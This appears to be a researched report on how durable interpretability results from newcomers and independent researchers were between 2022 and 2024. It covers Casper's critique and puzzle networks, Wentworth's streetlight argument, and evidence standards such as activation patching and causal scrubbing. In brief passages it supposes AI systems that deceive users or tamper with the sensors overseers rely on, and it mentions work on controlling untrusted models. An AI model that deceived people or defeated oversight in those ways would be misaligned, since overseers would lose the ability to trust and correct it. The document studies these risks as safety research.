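# How durable were the interpretability results produced by newcomers and independent researchers, 2022 to 2024?

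## What did newcomers to interpretability produce, and what is disputed about it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the training process and the data but do not write the resulting procedure, and in most cases nobody knows what it is.

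Researchers can also study such a program by comparing its inputs with its outputs, measuring how much each piece of an input contributed to an answer, or searching inside it for traces of a concept they already have in mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes a more ambitious mechanistic aim, which is to give a complete account of the computation, ideally as explicit as pseudocode. Much of the interest comes from people who worry about advanced AI and hope that reading a system's computation might reveal that it is deceiving its users, even when its answers look harmless.

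### The basic concepts in one example

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "Mary and John went to the market, and John handed the basket to", a competent model continues with "Mary". As it processes the sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents in these numbers, often as a direction, meaning a pattern of values that grows stronger when the property is present. One feature here could be "the name John has occurred twice". A **circuit** is a subset of the network's parts said to carry out one task. In this example, some parts might detect the repeated name and others might push the prediction towards the name that occurred only once. In 2022 a team from the nonprofit Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley published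 a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019.

Researchers use **ablation** to test whether a part of a model matters. They replace the part's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from another input, and check how the model's behavior changes. If the model now answers "John" as readily as "Mary", the part contributed to the task. In 2018 Bau and colleagues applied the method to an image generator. They identified the units most responsible for the trees in its pictures of churches, and when they ablated those units, the trees disappeared.

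**Activation patching** uses two runs of the model, one on the original sentence and one on a variant in which Mary hands over the basket, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher copies a single activation from the variant run into the original run and leaves everything else alone. If the answer flips from "Mary" to "John", that activation carried the information about who was giving and who was receiving. Patching gives a better idea of what a part of the model contributes than ablation, which can show that the model needs the part.

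Looking for a feature in a single neuron often fails, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is **superposition**, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that share the space interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs. In the market sentence, a neuron that responds to repeated names might also respond to French text, so a researcher who ablated it would damage both abilities and might misread the result.

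A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, small network used to separate the mixture. It learns to approximate each activation x as a weighted sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ. Each d is a direction from a learned list, which usually has many more entries than there are neurons, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name it. With luck, one direction tracks repeated names and another tracks French text.

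### Why newcomers arrived, and what they made

Until 2022 very few people worked on mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated slide deck whose timeline stops in January 2024, traces the field's early history almost entirely to Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and OpenAI and from 2021 at Anthropic. Its compiler could find nobody else who had worked on it before then.

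The field then quickly became easier to enter. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and editing a language model's activations. Small open models such as GPT-2 ran on cheap hardware. Nanda also published a list of about 200 open problems, so beginners did not need their own ideas. In January 2023 the organisers of Alignment Jam (2023), a series of weekend research contests, pointed entrants to the list. Beginners could also find teaching and peers in training programmes. ARENA taught the coding skills, and MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) paired promising applicants with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. Nanda, as a MATS mentor, asked applicants to spend roughly ten hours on a small open problem and show him how far they got. For the winter of 2023–24 he took 30 people into a remote training phase and kept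 ten.

Publishing was easy too. Most of this community read the forum LessWrong, where posts need no peer review, and a weekend's work could reach readers within days. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* (2023) collects posts from those contests, including Joseph Miller and Clement Neo's "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", which became one of the better known.

The work itself also attracted newcomers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety bootcamps for the French group EffiSciences and later became one of the trend's sharpest critics, described his early motive in hindsight as "I have a math/ML background, how can I recycle that?" People who defended the field against his criticism similarly said that interpretability gives quick feedback, has recognisable methods and suits anyone with machine-learning experience.

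Circuit studies multiplied, and by early 2024 the slide deck listed analyses of how models pick pronouns, compare numbers, complete code documentation, do arithmetic and answer multiple-choice questions, though not all of these came from newcomers. Other newcomers studied toy models, which are very small networks or networks trained on artificial tasks. A popular subject was grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Some worked on steering vectors, directions that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and some trained sparse autoencoders. The deck's timeline includes a July 2023 post on more than 600 interpretable features in a small language model, published three months before Anthropic's well-known paper on the same method.

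### Who counts as the community

Community-produced work means work by independent researchers, participants in training programmes, volunteer groups and small nonprofits, rather than by large laboratories and established academic groups. Some cases are hard to classify. Redwood Research had paid staff and a professional research agenda, and a Berkeley professor co-wrote its paper on the Mary-and-John circuit. EleutherAI began as an online volunteer collective and later became a nonprofit with employees. Nanda is even harder to classify, because he left Anthropic, did some of his most cited work as an independent, and then joined Google DeepMind, where he continued to mentor MATS scholars.

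The most workable rule is to classify a project by the positions its main contributors held at the time, whatever jobs they took afterwards. A MATS project then counts as community work even if its mentor works at a lab, though the mentor's contribution matters when judging what outsiders achieved on their own. Some newcomers also had research training, and in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 28% of scholars had a doctorate or were studying for one.

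### How concentrated were they?

The most quoted figures come from Segerie (2023), *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. It reports that 14 of the 16 final projects in the June 2023 round of ARENA were on interpretability. It also reports that at hackathons run by Apart Research, the nonprofit behind the Alignment Jam contests, interpretability events drew 3.12 times as many participants as events on other themes. Apart's own pages also suggest that interpretability was more popular, though by a smaller margin. *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which Nanda co-hosted, attracted 25 entries, while a contest on AI testing had 11 projects from 34 participants.

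These numbers cover only what beginners chose for practice, not the field's work as a whole. The organiser of that ARENA round objected to Segerie that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants drifted to interpretability partly because they had spent weeks around people who worked on it. The sample is also small, with sixteen projects from one cohort.

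We also can't tell from such counts what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Their concentration in interpretability had a downside if it drew them away from other safety research, but perhaps none if it drew them away from banking. The ARENA organiser said he chose interpretability over a career in finance. MATS asked its winter scholars, across all topics, what they would have done without the programme, and allowed more than one answer. Of these scholars, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So there was probably some displacement of other safety research, but far from one for one.

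MATS also provides a better count, because its scholars were further along and doing research meant for publication. For the summer 2023 programme (60 scholars), Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported that a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of model behaviour. For the following winter (63 scholars), *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, found that 52% of the closing talks involved interpretability of some kind and 37% involved mechanistic interpretability. These shares are large but far below ARENA's seven in eight.

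The size of the jump between the two cohorts is somewhat uncertain, because one percentage is based on projects and the other on talks. MATS also picks its mentors first and lets them choose scholars who suit their research, so the percentages partly reflect who was mentoring. The staff still thought 37% was too high, and planned to shift places towards evaluations, supervising AI systems stronger than their overseers, and keeping untrusted models under control. The mix mattered because the field was small. The staff estimated that it had about 500 technical people in total, so a programme of 60 could unintentionally change its balance. By the summer of 2024 MATS had grown to about 90 scholars.

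*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, with interpretability among the three largest categories. The organisations it lists under interpretability have around 120 researchers in total, or a fifth of the 2025 figure. This is the only estimate for paid staff, and it is rough, because the compiler counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as interpretability and none of Google DeepMind's. Still, a fifth is well below ARENA's share and below that of the winter MATS cohort, which suggests that beginners concentrated on interpretability more than professionals did.

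### Four ways to last

These headcounts don't measure the quality of the work. Judging that requires asking whether the work lasted, and people who argue about this often mean different things. A result may be reproducible, meaning that another researcher with the same model and data gets the same numbers. Its claim may survive re-testing, meaning that the conclusion still holds on new inputs, in other models or against a simpler explanation. Other researchers may build on it. Or it may help with a safety problem, such as detecting deception, and do so better than a method that needs fewer resources. A result is durable if it passes at least one of these tests, but it matters a good deal which one it passes.

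Reproducing a result is easy to confuse with showing that its general claim survives new tests. If a student reruns the published code for a Mary-and-John circuit and finds that the same parts of the model matter to the same degree, she has reproduced the result. If she then rewords the sentences and the model still answers correctly but through other parts, the original measurements still hold but the general claim does not.

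Sparse autoencoders show a wider gap between influence and usefulness. Outsiders helped start the work, Anthropic took the method much further, and a large literature followed. But in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda and Clymer (2025) discussed waning enthusiasm for the method and recent findings that called its practical value into question. Nanda was by then leading interpretability research at Google DeepMind, so this was an insider's assessment.

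### The dispute

Critics say that much of what newcomers produced was redundant, confined to toy problems and weakly tested. Segerie went further, arguing that any goal interpretability serves can probably be reached better without it, and that most juniors would be more useful elsewhere. Some people inside the field were impatient too. The slide deck's compiler, plainly an enthusiast, rated further circuit analysis two out of ten for excitement and judged that "far too many people" were doing it. Several of these complaints reflect a suspicion that newcomers picked problems because they were easy to study.

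Defenders point to the lines of research that outsiders opened. One MATS mentor said the biggest difference the programme had made was "the whole line of steering vectors", which grew out of a project on a maze-solving network. On this view, a few such successes can make up for many forgotten projects. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Segerie at length, thought it was a mistake to demand a use in advance, since nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone understood it. He regarded interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks work. But given Segerie's figures for junior researchers, he agreed that people were probably giving it too much weight.

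## Did newcomers study what was easy instead of what mattered?

Some people suspect that newcomers picked problems because they were easy, a bias known as the streetlight effect. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an MIT doctoral student who worked on interpretability himself, made the most detailed version of this charge against the field in a series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He then built two puzzles to test the people he was criticising. That June, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he blamed the field's low productivity partly on toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and a failure to scale.

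He judged the field as an engineer would. He thought interpretability tools should help people find and fix faults in AI systems, especially faults that ordinary testing misses because they appear only on rare inputs.

### Casper's four complaints

Casper began by criticising cherry-picked results, including those in a 2017 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues on feature visualisation, a technique that generates the image that a chosen neuron responds to most strongly. The images on the paper's cover are clear and easy to describe. Casper looked at random neurons in a public library of such images and found most of them much less clear. He saw a similar problem with circuits. A large network contains so many neurons and connections that a patient search will always find a few that seem to fit together. Someone who presents only those few, without accounting for the number of candidates, has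 a good hypothesis but little evidence for it.

Casper objected more to the toy models and tasks. His examples were neurons that detect curves in images, parts of language models that continue repeated text, the Mary-and-John circuit and a tiny network that does modular addition. None of these seemed especially relevant to safety, and the papers did not explain why the researchers had picked them. Casper compared this to p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many statistical tests and reports only the ones that worked. If a team tries several tasks and writes up only the one that came out cleanly, readers can't tell how often its method fails. The tasks also had solutions that a person could guess in advance. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the solution, so he expected that people would not be able to guess the causes of dangerous failures in advanced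 systems.

The third complaint was that the work depended on a lot of expert labour. In a May 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Casper divided mechanistic work into proposing a hypothesis about what a network computes and then testing it. He thought researchers were making progress on the testing. Proposing hypotheses seemed to him about as hard as automatic program-writing, which computer scientists have struggled with for decades, and he thought the field had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks where the hypothesis was easy. He wanted the safety community to prioritise automating this step over all other mechanistic work. Filan was less pessimistic. He argued that researchers can read every weight in the network, which makes the job more like translating a program than inventing one, and that partial tools might help, much as a type checker catches certain errors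 in code without understanding its purpose. Casper liked the idea but could think of few examples. Another reader thought full automation was too high a bar, and that it would be enough if human labour grew far more slowly than the network.

Casper complained that mechanistic interpretability had produced no tools that an engineer with a real problem would choose over the alternatives. He listed 21 or 22 papers that he thought did show useful diagnosis or debugging, most of them from outside the AI safety interpretability community. He also warned that finding a circuit is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers can get a working subnetwork for a task by deleting the parts of a network that don't help with it.

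Casper also called this research valuable and said his own thinking relied on it. He thought the work on curves and on modular addition left little doubt about how those networks operated, and he liked the ablation tests behind the Mary-and-John circuit. He accepted exploratory work in itself but objected that it took up most of the field's effort.

### How much of this applies to newcomers?

Casper's examples came mostly from laboratories. Researchers at Google and OpenAI did the work on images, and Anthropic published the work on repeated text. His closest examples to outsiders' research were Redwood's Mary-and-John circuit and Neel Nanda's addition network, both borderline cases of community work. So the critique contains no evidence about a typical hackathon entry or MATS project. Still, he thought the field should adjust its focus soon, partly because large efforts were under way to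 bring in junior researchers.

Much of it applies to newcomers anyway, because they took their problems and methods from these same papers. In his list of open problems, Nanda gave beginners a dozen ready-made toy models with one to four layers, and advised them to find a kind of text that a small model predicts well and work out how it does this. When one reader had loaded a model and felt lost, Nanda suggested looking for a task "with a somewhat algorithmic flavour", one that a person could write code to solve. This is reasonable advice for someone learning a technique, but it selects for the guessable tasks that Casper complained about. Results chosen this way are weak evidence of how well the same methods would do on tasks that nobody had screened.

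The complaint about unstated reasons fits newcomers less well, since Nanda was open about his reasons with the beginners who followed his list. He recommended toy models because they were much easier to make progress on. He accepted that the objection to them was "pretty valid" and thought researchers should test carefully whether the lessons carried over to larger models.

### Two networks with hidden rules

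Casper designed his puzzles so that researchers could not choose a convenient task. He wrote two rules for sorting inputs into two classes, trained a small network on each, and published the networks but not the rules. He asked researchers to find each rule and explain how the network worked. He and Nanda offered $1,500 for charity.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles at an Alignment Jam hackathon. They called themselves "two somewhat experienced researchers" and needed about 24 working hours per puzzle to find the basic solution, plus a few more days for tests and writing up. Their result is therefore some evidence of what the better community work could achieve, but little evidence of what beginners could do.

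The first network sorted small images of handwritten digits and got about 96% of unseen images right. Casper's rule added up the pixel differences between each image and one particular picture of a 1. Images with a small or large total belonged to class 1, and those in between to class 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, concentrated on a layer of 200 neurons near the network's output. When they plotted its activations in two dimensions, the images fell along a V, with class 0 at the corner. Next they generated the picture that excited each neuron most. Some neurons, 48 in all, responded to the shape of a 1. Another 31 responded to its photographic negative, and the remaining 121 did nothing. An image that excited either group strongly enough went into class 1. From this they worked out a score,

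S = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½),

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image and cᵢ is its brightness in the reference picture. Images whose score fell in a middle band belonged to class 0. This looks unlike Casper's rule but is nearly the same thing. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of the reference picture is either 0 or 1, then |xᵢ − cᵢ| = cᵢ − 2xᵢ(cᵢ − ½), so the total difference is a constant minus twice S. The formula matched 96.2% of the network's answers, and Casper confirmed that they had found the rule.

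Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also checked the mechanism by disabling each group of neurons. Setting the negative-detectors to zero gave misleading results because those neurons rest below zero when they detect nothing, so the two researchers set them to their lowest value instead. For images resembling the negative, this reduced the network to guessing, while removing the 1-detectors had little effect. For images resembling the 1, the pattern reversed. They then applied causal scrubbing, a strict test that replaces each activation with one from a different input wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Between 93% and 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

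Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Nobody had chosen the network to suit the method, and two people found its tidy mechanism in a few days. One of his published hints was the reference picture itself, which another entrant used to find the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the picture too, although Casper was confident that they would have succeeded without it. The hint doesn't affect the evidence for the mechanism, but it slightly weakens the evidence that interpretability could have recovered the rule unaided.

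The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. It received two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. A short program with square roots, several thresholds and a remainder after division by 8 determined the correct answer. Plotted as a grid of coloured squares, the correct answers form large curved regions crossed by irregular horizontal stripes. The network answered correctly for about 97% of the pairs it had not seen in training.

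In a follow-up with the same title, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input, hardly mattered here. When they fixed it at its average, 92.9% of the answers stayed the same. What remained was simple. Each number contributes to two running scores, and the network answers 1 only when both pass a threshold:

a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t.

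Here a, b, c and d are lists of stored values with one entry per number. Causal scrubbing preserved about 94% of the full network's answers. Casper's formula was not found, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could extract it because the network had memorised its training examples in compressed form and interpolated between them, rather than learning the formula.

Casper declared the puzzle solved with a qualification, and he and the winners disagreed about what the missing rule meant. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard it as a loss, because they had explained what the network did and the original rule would not have improved their predictions of its behaviour. Casper accepted that it was no general defeat, but he thought it counted against the common hope that networks contain neat programs that people can read. He thought it also counted against "microscope AI", the idea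 that people could learn new facts about the world by studying a network that has already learned them. The winners have the stronger argument on safety, since an overseer mainly needs to know what a system will do, but Casper is right that the result weakens the scientific hope.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, its writer's first technical post on LessWrong, later argued that the second network did contain a coherent algorithm. On this account, the network treats the grid row by row and combines a few basic operations, such as colouring the right-hand part of a row blue. The sum of four of its 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7% of its answers. The post also found more structure in attention than the winners had expected. Averaging out all eight attention heads left 92.9% of the answers unchanged, but sparing one of them raised this to 97.1%. The writer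 acknowledged not having independently validated the explanation.

Casper thought it was interesting that two careful analyses had produced such different accounts of the same process. Some of the difference is in how the process is described, because a list of colour patterns and crossing points for each row is also closer to a lookup table than to Casper's formula. But the dispute over attention is real, and it shows that an explanation can do well on a strict test and still leave out something that another researcher can find.

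There were only two networks, and Casper called both "completely toy". Several other people got stuck on the puzzles, while the winners finished sooner than he had expected. This suggests that skilled researchers can explain small networks they did not choose. Casper concluded from the second puzzle that people should expect very little progress towards thorough explanations of large models on tasks nobody had hand-picked. That may be right, but the puzzles give it limited support because neither involved a large model.

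Other people kept the puzzle format going, mainly for training. Alejandro Acelas designed three transformer puzzles with automatic scoring, because most exercises in the field don't tell learners whether they have discovered anything. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, was still running in 2026. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods, responded more directly to the complaint about task choice. It includes two tasks, Mary-and-John sentences and arithmetic, because researchers had studied them heavily, and two sets of multiple-choice questions because researchers had not. The stated reason was that repeated work on the same tasks can tune methods to a narrow range of cases. Casper had asked for this kind of explanation two years earlier.

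### The case for toy problems

Casper wrote that future challenges should not be toys. A reader objected that toy problems are open to more people, need less investment, and let a researcher make progress on one difficulty without having to solve several others at the same time. The reader added that toy problems suit new methods that are not yet good enough to justify large resources, and that the field can always discard the solutions that fail on larger models. Casper replied by citing his earlier argument that toy problems had helped make the field unproductive.

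Studying a toy model saves effort only if researchers later test the result on a larger model and drop it if it fails. If they keep citing the result without testing it, that benefit is lost.

Filan suggested a different use for toy networks, which was to learn which kinds of structure make a network understandable and then try to build large networks with that structure. He reasoned that large networks may be hard to read partly because nothing in their training encourages a readable structure. Casper was sympathetic and thought the safety community had neglected networks designed to be easier to interpret. Nanda mainly argued that small models can reveal parts that also occur in large ones. He pointed to induction heads, which continue repeated text. He and his colleagues first found them in two-layer models and then in every model they examined.

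The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, goes further and argues that people who want complete explanations of neural networks have spent too little effort on tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million. ARC says it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter model that handles lists of three numbers, but it has not fully explained the next one it seriously studied, which has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten.

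ARC sets a demanding standard. An explanation must let someone estimate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running the model on random examples. ARC's researchers worked out what several neurons in the 432-parameter model compute, and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that gets 99% of answers right. They still could not account for most of the neurons in the trained model, which gets 95.3%.

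This complicates the streetlight metaphor, because even a tiny model can be hard to explain fully. Casper complained that toy tasks have obvious solutions, and finding the second-largest number does have one. But knowing how a person would do it helped little in explaining how the network does it. By ARC's standard, most of the newcomers' toy work stopped well before the difficult part.

### Wentworth's argument about the whole field

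In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a broader version of this criticism in his essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. He claimed that most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, whether or not those problems are likely to determine humanity's survival.

The first mechanism is selection. Alice and Bob are hypothetical new researchers who enter a programme like MATS or win a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him because it is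 easier to see that he has produced something than to measure whether it matters. When this happens across a field, the researchers who stay are mostly those whose problems yield visible results.

The second is what Wentworth called "flinching away". Carol also studies latent knowledge, and realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failures they need to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and drifts back to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that partial progress is useful, or her friends may simply treat her work as worthwhile. Wentworth also blamed recruitment, because student clubs in the effective altruism movement were bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and he thought the hard problems needed roughly the technical background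 of a physics PhD.

The selection story fits interpretability newcomers well. They entered the field through hackathons, trial tasks and training programmes, which gave them little time to show results. Anyone who found a tidy circuit in that time had something to show, while anyone who discovered that a problem was intractable had much less. That makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that newcomers neglected what mattered. Wentworth assumed that the field was studying easy problems instead of important ones and tried to explain why, linking to earlier essays for the argument itself. He also conceded that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

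Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. He said this had been true of AI capabilities research, which had still progressed alarmingly fast. Wentworth agreed in general but said alignment had a worse problem, because its weakest ideas were also its most popular.

When Gao offered interpretability as a counterexample, however, Wentworth largely agreed, which was a considerable concession from the streetlight argument's best-known advocate. He considered 90% of the work poor, usually for streetlight reasons, but thought the pressures on the field were not too bad and that it was much closer to his idea of a healthy field. He said interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if humanity had about ten times more time than he expected.

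Others thought the essay dismissed too much. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model, but he called blanket dismissals silly and named sparse autoencoders among the mainstream work that excited him. A reviewer who returned to the essay a year later argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, since people's time is often better spent on problems where they can make progress. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following well-developed curiosity.

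These arguments mix two questions that call for different answers. Some of Casper's complaints are about evidence. Choosing a convenient task doesn't make a finding about that task false, but it exaggerates how well the method works in general. The remedy is to try the method on tasks someone else picked. Researchers can also test whether people can find hypotheses without large amounts of expert labour, and whether the resulting tools beat the alternatives.

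Wentworth's argument is mainly about priorities. Even if every toy result were correct, he would still object that the researchers should have worked on something else. Experiments can narrow that disagreement, for instance by showing whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, but they can't settle it. The answer also depends on how long people have before powerful AI arrives, and on how much an extra researcher could achieve on a problem nobody yet knows how to approach.

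## What counted as evidence for a circuit or a feature, and was the bar too low?

Between 2022 and 2024, people who claimed to have found a circuit or a feature relied on several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

The quickest way to gather evidence about what a neuron does is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. If they are all in French, a researcher calls it a French neuron. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is based only on the neuron's strongest activations in the texts she searched. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the top examples for one neuron can suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets. She also can't tell from the examples what the rest of the model does with the neuron's output.

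In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue from December of that year, Neel Nanda debated the field's progress with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. They discussed a French neuron that Nanda's team had reported. One of the Redwood researchers suggested that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens only in French text. He expected that predicting the neuron's value from the label "French" would miss much of what the model actually used. Nanda agreed that the neuron's role was probably subtler than the label. His team had checked it only on the proceedings of the European Parliament, and the model had several French neurons, some far more important than others.

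Ablation adds causal evidence, because a model that gets worse without a part must have been using it for something. However, the result depends on what replaces the part. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argued against the two usual replacements, zero and the part's average value. Researchers normally want to test whether a part carries information relevant to the task, but the model may never meet these values in practice, in which case the test shows how a slightly different model behaves. Redwood preferred to insert the part's value on another, randomly chosen input, which keeps the values realistic and removes only their connection to the current input.

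Even a careful ablation can make an important part of a model look unimportant, because later parts sometimes compensate for its loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. In the Mary-and-John circuit, three attention heads, units that move information from one word to another, do most of the copying of the right name into the prediction. When researchers remove all three, later heads change their behaviour and restore some of the preference for the right name.

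### Activation patching and the subspace illusion

Activation patching is more specific, because copying in a component's activation from another run tests what information it carries. But a component may carry many features at once, so by 2023 researchers were also patching single directions inside a component:

patched activation = a + (p′ − p)v

Here a is the activation in the current run, v is a direction of length one, p measures how far a extends along v, and p′ is the same measurement from the other run. A computer search can find a direction whose patch reliably changes the answer, but this does not by itself show that the model stores the feature there.

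Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange did the work as MATS participants. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and it computes its output as

0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3).

Only unit 3 determines the network's normal output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 can affect the output but is zero on every normal input. Suppose the current input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), so the units now hold (3, 2, 1). The output, twice unit 2 plus unit 3, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The network never uses the patched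 direction to produce its normal answers, even though the result makes it look like the place where x is stored. The patch works by using the variation in unit 1 to make unit 2 nonzero, which activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In the Mary-and-John task, a direction in one block of neurons appeared to encode the order of the names, although the original circuit analysis had found that the block contributed almost nothing. In a second case, a dormant pathway would explain why other researchers had been able to change a fact in a model by editing weights that did not seem to store it. The team also used the same search to find a direction that did encode the order of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments on how the model used it.

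Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test for it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). The test splits a direction into the part that the next weights read and the part they ignore, and treats the direction as suspect if patching the readable part alone has a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues applied it to unit 3, which alone passes the input to the output in the copying network. The readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a direction that both sides consider sound. They also thought the GPT-2 evidence was weak. Patches in its neuron blocks produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the model gets 91.6% of the task right, so they concluded that the search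 had failed to find anything.

The reply weakens the test more than the warning. Someone who knew only that the halfway patch worked perfectly would still have named the wrong units. Wu and colleagues agreed that such directions would be common in real models, but regarded them as facts about the geometry of activations. They also credited the paper with pushing the field forward. Two trainees and their mentor had found a pitfall in a technique they were using themselves, in the same year that its inventors published it.

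### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually tests one part at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, by making all the swaps that the explanation implies should be harmless. Redwood's example is a network that reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and neither part C nor the third number matters. The procedure is as follows:

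1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part in the explanation, pick a random input on which the explanation gives that part the same answer. For part A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace whatever the explanation implies the part ignores. Part A should need only the first number, so the second and third numbers it receives come from another random input.
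4. Give each part that the explanation leaves out, such as C, its activation on a random input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork, record how well it does, and repeat many times.

If the explanation is right, the swaps should hardly change performance. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so it is more likely to fail. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Testing two different pairs of claims about its mechanism preserved 88% and 84% of its performance, and testing all three claims together preserved 72%. The team also tested induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model. The simple textbook account recovered 35% of performance, even on text chosen because induction was likely to help. After several refinements, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead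 of one, the account recovered 86%.

A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It can also give a high score to an explanation that omits parts of the model that work against the behaviour. On inputs where a shortcut works, parts that counteract it only hurt performance, so an explanation that ignores them can look complete.

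Few people adopted this stricter test, although it was available from 2022. Shlegeris later wrote that it was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad, so they had little incentive to get it working. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did on Casper's puzzles. Redwood itself gave up interpretability within months, partly because of the test's results. The test also had problems, and one of its inventors admitted that he no longer knew what a score of 20% or 50% meant.

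### Loss recovered and the copy-suppression head

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. Loss recovered places an explanation on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the full model, L_ablated is its loss without the component, and L_explained is its loss when the proposed explanation replaces the component. Suppose these are 3.00, 3.10 and 3.023. The explanation recovers (3.10 − 3.023) / (3.10 − 3.00) = 0.077 / 0.10, or 77%, of the loss increase caused by removing the component.

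The researcher chooses the lower reference point, and that choice greatly affects the score. If the researcher had used a badly broken model with a loss of 4.00, the same explanation would have scored 97.7%. Redwood's bracket scores used the loss with the correct answers shuffled as the lower reference point, so they are not comparable with scores that use the loss with a component ablated.

Many circuit studies also tested their explanations on narrow sets of prompts, such as the Mary-and-John sentences, and a component may do something quite different on other text. The most demanding evidence in use by 2023 was a test on the full data distribution, the whole range of text the model was trained on.

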